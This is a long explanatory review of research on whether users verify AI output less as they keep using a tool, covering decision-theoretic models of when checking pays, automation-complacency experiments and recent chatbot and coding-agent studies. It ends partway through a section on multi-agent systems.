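# Do experienced users check AI output less? How checking changes with repeated use

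## What checking AI output involves and what would count as a decline

People who use AI tools at work decide many times a day whether to rely on an output, such as a suggested piece of code, a legal draft with citations or a figure for a report. Many AI mistakes look like good work, and the user is often the last person who can catch them. Verification effort is the time and attention a person spends, and the steps they take, to find out whether an AI output is right before relying on it. The concern is that this effort falls as someone uses the same tool for longer, even when they have the skill to find the errors. Decades before chatbots existed, psychologists were studying a similar problem in pilots, who may stop watching an automated system that rarely fails.

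*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented analyst, Alex, whose company sells products online. Alex wants to know how many distinct products bought in November were later returned. He uploads a table of orders to an AI assistant and asks how many items bought that month were returned. The assistant writes and runs code, explains its steps and answers five. The right answer is two. The assistant added up the units returned instead of counting distinct products.

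On his first day with the assistant, Alex might filter the table himself, find two returned products instead of five, and look for the reason. After six months and several hundred good answers, he might just read the explanation, skim the code and accept the five, as he does in Gu and colleagues' account.

### The steps of a check

After six months, Alex still reads the explanation and looks at the code, but he no longer does his own count, which had exposed the error. Checking has four steps: deciding whether to check, inspecting the output, comparing it with independent evidence, and correcting or rejecting it. A user can do less of any of these steps while doing the others as before.

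Checking starts with deciding whether an output needs it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle false statements from chatbots, uses the word skepticism for recognising that a response may be wrong or may need verification. It describes two ways users become skeptical. They may notice something odd in the output, such as an implausible figure, or they may know that a certain kind of content, such as citations, often goes wrong. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that users who check only what looks suspicious will skip the errors that are hard to see. If only this step declined, a user who once checked every output might check one in ten, but as thoroughly as before. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial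 Intelligence Use* (2025) observes that verification can also become a routine habit, in which case the user checks without deciding to each time.

Inspection means looking at the output itself. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) examines developers who work with coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands over many steps. These developers review an agent's work by, among other things, reading the diff, a line-by-line record of what changed, and working out the approach behind the change. Gu and colleagues distinguish between an analyst asking what the AI did and asking whether the resulting data makes sense. Alex asked only what the AI did. Inspection declines when a user who once read the code now reads the summary above it instead, even if they still open every output and run the same tests.

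Users can also compare the output with something outside it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorts scientists' own accounts of how they check AI-written code, with separate categories for consulting documentation, comparing the output with a known result and running a suite of tests. Another category is running the code to see that it produces no errors, a test that Alex's code would have passed. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) argues that a second view of the data is a meaningful check only if it does not share intermediate results with the first, and that even then agreement shows consistency, not correctness. Asking the assistant whether its own answer is right is a weak check because it lacks this independence.

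Last, the user acts on the results of the check. A reviewer may notice as many problems as before but let more of them pass. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish reliance, meaning whether the response affects the user's decision, from skepticism and verification, because a person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without having found a specific error.

A user who does less of one step may still check as much overall by moving the effort elsewhere, for example from reading code to writing tests. A missed error also doesn't prove that nobody checked. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) defines a check by the attempt, not the result, so someone who examines the evidence and reaches the wrong verdict has checked, while someone who copies a correct verdict from the assistant has not. Blanchard and colleagues say that most studies measure reliance and fewer measure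 the steps before it. A study that measures only reliance can show that people let more errors through without showing which step failed.

### Acceptance, overreliance and complacency

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of AI suggestions shown that the user accepts. It counts good and bad suggestions together, so a high rate may not be a problem. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results but does not meet that standard. Researchers therefore often measure reliance on good and bad outputs separately, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible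 AI* (2025) explains.

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trusting behaviour. Researchers usually measure the attitude with questionnaires, but they have to observe the behaviour. Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a tool and how often it is right. A user who started out too suspicious becomes better calibrated by trusting more. To calibrate their trust, users need to learn afterwards whether the outputs they accepted were correct, which is called outcome feedback. Trattner's model assumes such feedback after every claim. Alex got it only because two colleagues happened to have done the same analysis by hand, and without them he would have remembered the five as one more correct answer.

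Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers disagree about how to identify it. Some infer complacency only when an operator has missed an error, which Merritt and colleagues find somewhat circular because it makes the assumed consequence part of the definition. Others compare the operator's rate of checking with an optimal rate. The second approach is sounder but demanding, because somebody has to work out the optimal rate. It also allows that checking less can be sensible. If nobody will ever use Alex's figure, for example, skimming the code may be enough.

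Habituation is a weakening response to something that recurs without consequence, such as an approval prompt. The review *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard definition, published by Rankin and colleagues in 2009, which excludes sensory or muscle fatigue. Habituation is a mechanism, while calling someone complacent is a judgement about how much checking the situation called for. A person can be habituated without being complacent, or the reverse. Eye-tracking studies also measure dwell time, which is how long a person's eyes stay on an item or a window showing it stays open. Dwell time gives evidence of inspection but not of whether the person understood what was on the screen.

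### Two meanings of "experienced user"

Tool experience is how long or how often a person has used a given AI tool. Domain expertise is skill in the work itself, with or without AI. An "experienced user" could have either. One participant in the study by Gu and colleagues, a consultant with 26 years of experience, was as new to the purpose-built interface as the other participants. A student who has used a chatbot daily for two years has tool experience but little domain expertise.

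Prior experience and domain knowledge need not affect checking in the same direction. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of how people respond to false output, treats them as separate influences on the willingness to verify. Domain knowledge also affects whether checking finds errors. In interviews the AI company Anthropic (2025) held with its own staff, a security engineer recalled a proposed solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a flaw that only someone with experience would recognise.

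Experience with a tool is hard to separate from experience in the job, because people who use a tool at work for six months also gain six months of practice at the work itself. An analyst who has become better at analysis may find the same errors in half the time, which would look like a decline in checking if only time were measured.

### Four explanations for rising acceptance

A firm's analysts may accept a larger share of an AI assistant's answers in June than they did in January because the assistant has been updated under the same name and more of its answers are right. This problem affects any study of real work over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of people reviewing code written by AI agents, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note that all four agents they analysed were updated during the study and that they had no direct measure of the code's quality over time.

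Alternatively, the analysts may have learned what to ask for. Alex may now write "distinct products" where he once wrote "items", or he may answer the awkward questions himself. Engineers interviewed by Anthropic described giving AI tasks whose results they could easily verify. A user who chooses requests this way sees fewer errors from the same tool and needs to do less work for each check.

The share of users who check may also fall because the group's membership has changed, even if no individual checks less. Suppose five of ten analysts always compare the answer with the source data and five never do. If three of the careful ones stop using the tool, the share who compare falls from one half to two in seven. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) raises this survivorship problem about its own comparison of newer and older users, because people who signed up a year earlier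 and then left do not appear in the data.

The remaining explanation is that people now look for errors in this kind of output less than they once did. This has more than one cause. Yu and colleagues distinguish reviewers who have reasonably come to trust an agent from those who face a growing backlog and those who approve by reflex.

The table gives what each explanation predicts if it is the only thing going on.

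| Explanation | Errors in the output that users see | Effort the same person spends on comparable output | Planted errors the same person accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool improved | Fewer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The user learned to choose tasks | Fewer in the user's own tasks, unchanged on a fixed set | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Careful users left | Unchanged | Unchanged, though the group average falls | Unchanged, though the group average rises |
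| Scrutiny fell | Unchanged | Less | More |

Real cases will be mixtures, and the first and last rows are especially hard to distinguish because a better tool is a good reason to check less. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions made from uncertain evidence, helps with part of this problem. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it to separate sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from correct output, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before accepting output. The calculation needs two numbers, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls the hit rate H (the share of correct advice the person follows) and the false alarm rate F (the share of incorrect advice the person follows). In the standard version, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

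Suppose Alex at first accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. His sensitivity is 2.12 and his criterion is −0.22. If six months later he accepts 97% and 40%, his sensitivity is almost unchanged at 2.13, but his criterion has dropped to −0.81. He can still tell good answers from bad, but he now needs less evidence to accept one. If he accepts 90% and 60% instead, his sensitivity has halved to 1.03. He lets more errors through in both cases, but only the second suggests that he has stopped gathering the information that would reveal them. The first may even be an improvement, because *Beyond AI advice* shows that following more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. Sensitivity can also fall when a person's effort hasn't changed. If an updated tool no longer makes its obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are harder to spot, and the person will miss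 a larger share of them. To tell these cases apart, researchers need errors of equal difficulty at both dates and some record of what the person did.

### Which studies can show a person changing

A single survey compares different people, so it can show that long-time users report less checking than newcomers even if no individual has changed. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* illustrates this with an example about typing, which it credits to the methodologist Hamaker. People who type fast may also be more accurate than slower typists, even if each person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. Comparing people therefore can't establish what happens when one person speeds up.

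Research on ageing has the same problem. *Two-Year Follow-Up Study of the Relationship Between Brain Structure and Cognitive Control* explains that comparing young and old people at one moment mixes the effect of ageing with differences between generations and with the effect of testing only survivors. Similarly, people who adopted AI tools early may have been more trusting or more technical from the start than those who adopted them later. Comparing users within the same narrow kind of task, as Anthropic did for its March 2026 report, removes some of these differences but still leaves out people who stopped using the tools.

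Surveys can ask people to recall how their checking has changed. Kelley and colleagues, who ran their survey over a single week in May 2025, quote a respondent who recalled checking AI results at first and becoming more trusting after extended use. This account is useful, but nobody measured how much the respondent checked at the beginning.

Repeated measurement follows the same people over time. Yu and colleagues studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents (a pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base that others review before it is accepted). They compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. Because each person is compared only with themselves, careful reviewers who quit after three reviews cannot produce the trend, but the results apply only to people who kept reviewing. Yu and colleagues also estimated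 the effect of accumulated reviews separately from that of the calendar date, because the tools are updated over time. This helps, but no calculation can fully separate the two effects, because any one reviewer's count of reviews rises as the date advances.

Studies that follow people over time also lose some of them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of chatbot users on another subject, began with 1,182 participants and had 439 about a year later. Its analysis used a Heckman correction, which models who is likely to return and adjusts the estimates accordingly. The correction is only as good as that model, and in a study of checking, the people who stop answering questionnaires could well be the ones who have stopped checking.

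The cleanest design would give the same professionals the same version of a tool for months, insert wrong answers of equal difficulty, and log what they open, compare and change. But people check more carefully once they know there are errors to find. Gu and colleagues put a deliberate error in their tutorial task to encourage vigilance, which was reasonable for studying how analysts check but would undermine a study of whether they keep checking over time.

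## Why a run of correct answers makes checking seem not worth the cost

Alex, the analyst who accepted a wrong count of returned products, had a reason to stop counting them himself, since his own count took time and on most days would only have confirmed the assistant's answer. With rough numbers for the time checking takes and the risk of skipping it, one can work out when a sensible person should stop checking and how that person can stop too early.

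### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check catches an error that is there, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of the check. Minutes of work are a convenient unit for L and c. A user who accepts the output unchecked can expect to lose p × L. A user who checks pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the check misses an error, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper choice when

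p × d × L > c.

Dividing both sides by d × L shows that checking is worthwhile when p is above the threshold c / (d × L). L should leave out the time needed to fix the error, because the user spends that time even when the check catches the error. The rule assumes that a check never leads the user to throw away a correct output.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a more general version, in which the worker chooses how much effort s to put into checking. The net gain from checking is (1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s), where 1 − p_a is the AI's error rate, φ(s) is the chance of detecting an error at that effort, and C_v(s) is the cost of checking. The term in square brackets replaces L. When the worker catches an error, they can redo the task at a cost of C_w. With probability p_w they succeed, which brings the benefit b and avoids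 the loss ℓ.

### How fifteen correct answers end the checking

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI. The users said that how closely they checked its output depended on the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the tool. One had checked the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

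Suppose a new user expects about one output in ten to be wrong but isn't sure. A Beta(1,9) distribution can represent this belief. Its mean is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and it is easy to update, because each error adds one to the first number and each correct output adds one to the second. Suppose also that a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that a missed error loses the user an hour. Checking then saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above a threshold of 2 / (0.8 × 60), or 4.2%.

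For the first output, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes and takes 2, so the user checks. After n correct outputs in a row, the user's expected error rate is 1/(10 + n). After 14, a check saves as much time as it takes. After 15, the expected error rate is 4% and a check saves only 1.92 minutes, so the user stops checking, even though the tool hasn't changed and the user is just as attentive.

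The sudden stop comes partly from assuming that a check takes either two minutes or no time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) lets the user check for any length of time V and assumes that the chance of finding an error, if there is one, is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is 1.24 minutes, a two-minute check catches 80% of errors, as in the example. Under Lijo's formula, the best checking time is κ × ln(p/q), where q = κ/L is the error rate at which the user should stop checking altogether, here 2.1%.

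| Correct outputs so far | Expected error rate | Average saving from a two-minute check | Best length if the user can vary it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4.8 minutes | 117 seconds |
| 5 | 6.7% | 3.2 minutes | 87 seconds |
| 15 | 4.0% | 1.9 minutes | 49 seconds |
| 30 | 2.5% | 1.2 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 39 | 2.0% | 1.0 minute | 0 seconds |

A user who can vary the length of the check shortens it gradually and stops checking after 39 correct answers. If the user's estimate of the error rate is right throughout, the share of outputs that go out with an error stays at about 2.1% as long as any checking continues. Lijo concludes that a better model speeds up such a user's work but doesn't reduce the errors in it.

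Fifteen correct answers are still weak evidence that the estimate is right. A tool that errs 8% of the time has a 29% chance of producing fifteen correct outputs in a row. Even under the user's updated belief, there is a 36% probability that the true error rate is above the 4.2% threshold. Before anyone stops checking, Lijo asks for enough clean audits to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold. That takes roughly 3 divided by the threshold, or about 71 audits in this example.

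The user who stops checking at fifteen has still made the better choice for the next output, but a check also gives information about later outputs. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of a multi-step AI task, makes the related point that as errors become rare, checking serves less to catch them and more to keep the user's trust in line with the tool's performance. A user who takes later outputs into account would therefore still check occasionally below the threshold.

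### When missed errors count as successes

So far the user has known for certain that each output was correct. Now suppose that the true error rate is 8%, that a check catches only half of the errors, and that nobody reports the ones it misses. The user finds errors in 4% of outputs and remembers the other 96% as correct, although some of them were wrong. The weaker check raises the threshold to 2 / (0.5 × 60), or 6.7%. The 4% the user has seen is below that, so the user stops checking. But a check would still save an average of 0.08 × 0.5 × 60 = 2.4 minutes and take only 2. A user who starts from the same Beta(1,9) belief stops checking after six outputs with no detected errors, and 78% of users would find none in their first six.

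The mistake is counting the weakness of the check twice, once in the 4% and again in the threshold. A user who knew the check caught half of all errors could divide 4% by 0.5 to get the true error rate. It would be simpler to multiply the share of outputs in which checks find an error by the hour each error would have wasted, which also gives 2.4 minutes. This method doesn't require knowing d, but it works only while the user is still checking.

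After that, the estimate can drift away from the tool's real error rate. If the user counts every unchecked output as a success, another hundred outputs bring the expected error rate down to 0.9%, whether the tool still errs 8% of the time or an update has raised the rate to 20%. If client complaints then reveal some errors, it would take eight of them to raise the expected rate back above 6.7%, as calculated from the Beta distribution.

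People don't keep a tally like this, and a single visible failure can affect them strongly, though perhaps briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained defects that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came directly after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

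*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates this loop with 400 users who repeatedly choose between doing a task alone, accepting an AI's answer and verifying it. They learn the true quality of an answer only if they verify it, while an unverified answer gives them a weaker and more favourable signal. On its own, this had a small effect. With a poor AI, average trust ended at 0.534 on a scale from 0 to 1 for users who didn't observe its errors through verification, against 0.497 for those who did. The effect was much larger once users could also see their peers accepting unchecked answers and became more inclined to do the same. On hard tasks with a poor AI, the share of decisions in which users verified fell from 29% to 0.2% as peer influence increased. These figures depend on the parameters Biswas chose and are not estimates for any real workplace.

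### The theory of optimal monitoring

Engineers worked on the same trade-off long before AI assistants, for people who supervise automatic machinery. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, reviews this work with power stations and aircraft cockpits in mind. An operator there can look at only one instrument at a time and must decide how often to look at each. One answer comes from the sampling theorem in communication theory, by which 2W readings per second are enough to follow a signal that contains no frequency above W cycles per second. Moray describes a 1966 experiment by Senders and colleagues in which people watched four meters that fluctuated at different speeds. After several hours of practice, they looked at each meter about as often as the theorem required, without being aware of it. They were right to look at the slow meters only rarely, because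 those meters needed fewer readings.

The theorem leaves out the cost and value of a look. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for finding the wait between looks that has the highest payoff. As Moray explains it, a reading loses value as it ages because the process drifts away from it, but waiting longer spreads the cost of each look over more time. The supervisor should look again when the remaining value of the last reading minus the cost per unit of time is at its peak. To extend the rule to several instruments, Moray adds the chance of missing something elsewhere to the cost of each look. By the same logic, recounting returned products takes time that Alex could spend on an analysis that is more likely to be wrong.

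*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports that some theorists argue it is adaptive to check a reliable system less. In the study's experiment, 193 people used an automated adviser to choose uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions. Those whose adviser was right 90% of the time decided faster and more accurately than those whose adviser was right 65% of the time, but they also showed more overreliance. This is roughly what we would expect if users weigh the effort of checking against the chance of finding an error, since those who check less because errors are rare will miss more of the errors that remain.

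However, higher reliability doesn't always justify less monitoring. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated, and finds that it didn't depend on how reliable the automation was. Relative to this strategy, people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made them less efficient.

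### What people misjudge

The theory describes what a person who knows p, d and L should do, but users have to guess all three.

Moray reports that people estimating p give too much weight to early events in a series and are slow to revise their view afterwards. They may therefore trust a tool for months because it did well in its first week. Moray worries more that people may come to treat rare events as impossible and stop checking the instrument that would show them. People may also stop checking simply because they never find anything, just as unrewarded behaviour dies out in learning theory. Neither this process nor habituation requires an estimate of p.

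Misjudgement can also lead people to check too much. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people with the optimal strategy in a prediction task where each look had a cost. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between looks, even when a long interval was best.

Checking too much usually does less harm than checking too little. In Lijo's main example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, and missing one loses the user ten hours. A user who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value spends about 12 fewer minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. A user who believes it is ten times its true value loses only 7 minutes. Lijo also gave false error rates to an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was checking short financial briefs. The true rate was 30%. When the reviewer was told 3%,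 it looked up no figures in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, none did. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the whole loss came from not looking. People may behave differently, but the experiment isolates the effect that a wrong estimate of p can have.

Users may be even worse at judging d, because missing an error feels the same as checking output that has none. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The 39% includes people who barely looked, so it probably understates the share that a determined checker would catch. Participants had rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Self-rated skill in Python was associated with fixing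 more defects, but experience with AI agents was not.

L is also hard to judge because the person who skips the check often isn't the one harmed by the error. Huang and colleagues give the worker and the employer separate stakes. In their illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. If a check is worth doing when the stake is 26 but not when it is 14, the worker can estimate everything correctly, stop checking and leave the employer worse off. Huang and colleagues show that a better AI can lower the quality of some workers' output in this way, since it gives them more reason to delegate and less to check.

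### Fewer errors in larger tasks

If newer models made fewer errors and nothing else changed, p would fall and users would be right to check less. But users also give better models larger tasks, which changes every term in the rule.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that longer tasks offer more opportunities for error. Suppose an older model makes a mistake in 2% of steps and is given five-step tasks, while a newer one makes a mistake in 0.5% of steps and is given forty-step tasks. If any mistake spoils the result and the steps fail independently, the older model gets 9.6% of its tasks wrong and the newer one 18%. The newer model's user receives nearly twice the share of faulty results, even though the model makes a quarter as many mistakes per step. A user who still expects only one result in two hundred to be wrong will see almost no reason to check.

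The check also takes longer. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, contains work that takes an expert 404 minutes on average, and Lijo notes that reviewing the result takes 109 minutes. Suppose that for the forty-step task a missed error wastes four hours and a careful review catches 40% of errors. The review then saves about 17 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes 15 minutes but not if it takes 30, even though almost one result in five is wrong. In the second case, the user might do better to split the task up or do it by hand, but a simple choice between checking and accepting leaves out those options.

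Many users instead look for a quicker check. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual parts. Such shortcuts can satisfy the rule while catching very few errors. In the forty-step example, a two-minute glance that catches only 5% of errors saves about as much time as it takes.

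The ability to catch errors may also fade if errors become rare. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a model in which people maintain their skill by diagnosing the AI's failures and lose it steadily over time. To keep their skill constant, they must work through a share γ / (φπ + γ) of cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the rate of learning from failures and γ the rate of forgetting. If γ is a twentieth of φ, this share is 33% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 71% when it fails in 2%. The effect is weaker if people also learn from checking correct outputs, but it disappears only if they learn as much from those as from failures. A user who checks less because the tool has improved may therefore be losing some of the skill that made checking worthwhile.

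## Experiments that count checks over repeated use

If a run of correct answers makes checking seem not worth the effort, people should check less as the run gets longer. An experiment can test this by giving people a tool that works for a while, recording what they look at, and then making the tool fail. Psychologists first ran such experiments with simulated cockpits and control rooms. Three studies from 2026 cover repeated use of chatbots and AI agents.

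### From missed failures to counted checks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people operate a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were much worse than the others at noticing the system's failures. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was.

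Parasuraman and colleagues described this as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. But they inferred complacency from missed failures, the approach that Merritt and colleagues find somewhat circular. Singh, Tiwari and Singh did the same in a later experiment with 120 non-pilots, defining complacency as the inability to detect a malfunction.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, directly counted the checks made by participants supervising a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on and an automated aid named the cause, such as a leaking valve. The participant could order the repair at once or first look at tank levels, flow meters and graphs of recent readings. The screen hid each of these until the participant clicked on it, then showed it for ten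 seconds, so the clicks recorded every look.

For each fault, the researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needed to confirm or reject the diagnosis. A simple fault required two readings and a harder one three or four. The hardest required two readings and two interventions in the system to tell similar faults apart. The main measure was the share of these steps that a person completed between the alarm and the repair order. The researchers also recorded how many readings people opened from a wider set that included useful but inessential ones.

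### Eighteen correct diagnoses and a wrong one

The first experiment had 56 engineering students who had trained on the system the day before. Fourteen diagnosed every fault by hand. The other 42 had the aid for three 40-minute blocks, in one of three versions that differed in how much of the repair they took over. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid's first 18 diagnoses were correct, and its 19th was wrong.

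Over the three blocks, the students opened fewer of the useful readings but still completed about 93.5% of the necessary steps. The time between the alarm and their repair order did not change significantly. Manzey and colleagues conclude that the students had learned which readings they needed. The total number of clicks alone would have suggested that the students were checking less carefully, when they had mostly become more skilled.

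Checks were less complete when they took more work. The students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students whose aid did the entire repair checked the least. They usually opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions.

The students probably kept checking largely because the researchers had told them to. Saving time can't have been the main reason for so much checking. A wrong repair order wasted at least the 60 seconds the repair took, but only one diagnosis in 19 was wrong. A perfect check would save about three seconds per fault on average, which is less than it takes to open and read several displays. Office workers with an AI assistant are rarely told so clearly to check, so their checking may be less stable.

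### Does a longer run of successes matter?

A second experiment, with 88 engineering students, varied the length of the run. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment, explains the idea behind it as two feedback loops. In the first, correct advice raises trust, so people put less effort into checking, and still less if nothing goes wrong. In the second, failures lower trust and make people check more.

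Half the students received a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and the other half after twenty. In each half, some students had seen the aid fail once at the beginning.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The length of the run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, three fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after twenty correct ones than after five, but that could easily be chance. Seeing an earlier failure mattered more. Of the 44 students who had not seen one, 9 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. This is one reason some researchers recommend including deliberate failures in training.

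The click records show the same pattern. Among the students who received twenty correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and the others opened 92.0%. Neither figure changed significantly over four half-hour blocks. Trust, however, rose as correct diagnoses accumulated, and after an early failure it took about twenty correct ones to recover. The students who regained their trust still checked as thoroughly as before, so anyone who measured only trust, by questionnaire, would have wrongly inferred that checking declined.

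In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, by contrast, the effect of a visible failure seemed to fade after a single correct task. Feedback may explain the difference. In the life-support simulation, the alarm turned green only after a correct repair order, so the students learned whether each diagnosis they accepted was right. The programmers' code could pass all the supplied tests and still be defective.

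### Looking without seeing

The click records could not show whether people took in what they opened. In the first experiment, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis, while 1 of the 14 working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. Of those 18, 11 had opened every reading needed to tell that the aid's diagnosis was wrong.

Manzey and colleagues then compared how long the students spent on each reading. While the aid was right, the students who would later catch its error spent about as long as those who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, as if they had noticed a mismatch. The others went through the contradictory readings at their usual pace.

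In the second experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, and the researchers asked what the student had seen. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had skipped necessary readings. The other five had opened all the necessary readings, but four could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Three of those four recalled a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but the flow on their screen had been much lower. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar trouble remembering.

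The researchers call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. Of the four steps of a check, these students completed the first two, deciding to check and opening the right information, but failed to compare it with the diagnosis. Alex could likewise open the returns table every time out of habit and no longer notice that it lists two products instead of five, and a record of what he opened would show no decline in checking.

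The experiments don't show that this inattention grows with use. Most students saw only one wrong diagnosis, at the end, so there was no earlier one to compare it with.

### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey had already offered an explanation in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argue that when several tasks compete for people's limited attention, people move it away from whatever the automation appears to be handling. This fits the 1993 finding that people missed failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but not when monitoring was their only task. It could also account for both ways of missing a wrong diagnosis, because people can withdraw attention by not opening a reading or by opening it without thinking about it. How much attention they withdraw depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

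The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it. Manzey and colleagues cite two studies of airline automation as examples. In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), pilots had to respond to ice forming on the aircraft. A decision aid improved their responses when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, because they followed its advice even though the aircraft's movements contradicted it. In a later simulator study, pilots looked at the display showing the mode of their flight management system and still got the mode wrong.

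Domain expertise is therefore not enough to protect people from overreliance. These studies show only that experts can be inattentive at a given moment, not that they check less the longer they use a tool.

Having other tasks to attend to doesn't always reduce checking either. The students in the life-support simulation had two other jobs, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon as soon as it appeared. They still opened nearly all the necessary readings, although some students seem to have given them little thought.

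### Checking over a session with current AI

The two studies that most directly suggest a decline in checking with current AI took between 20 minutes and three hours. The first, *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026), recruited 917 people through an online platform to answer questions about news and history. In each of three rounds, participants answered three questions using three YouTube videos. The videos lasted under a minute for some people and one to five minutes for others. About two thirds could also ask an AI assistant that had access to the videos.

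These participants relied more on the assistant as the rounds went on. From the first round to the third, the number who watched the relevant part of a video without asking the assistant fell by 10% for short videos and 6% for long ones. The number who asked the assistant and didn't watch that part rose by 15% and 17%, respectively.

This shift shows people handing over more of the work to the assistant and accepting more of its answers without looking at the source. It is not quite a decline in checking, because someone who watches the video without asking the assistant has no AI output to check. Relying on the assistant more may have been sensible, since it had been right in the first two rounds and had saved time.

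In the third round of Møller and colleagues' experiment, some participants' assistants began giving false but plausible answers without warning. Among those who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to around 20%, but average confidence stayed close to the experiment's overall average of 4.5 out of 5. Others became suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video in 15.7% of cases when it was giving false answers, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. With long videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%. Even after two rounds of good answers, an answer that seemed implausible could prompt a check, although most people accepted what they were told.

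In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) watched 13 employees of an industrial research lab work with several AI agents at once. The agents followed a plan drawn as a diagram, which assigned each step to an agent that could search the web, calculate, write code or reason about everyday facts. Each participant received eight tasks with plans that could contain errors, and had to correct any errors and get the right answer. The study took each participant between 70 and 171 minutes.

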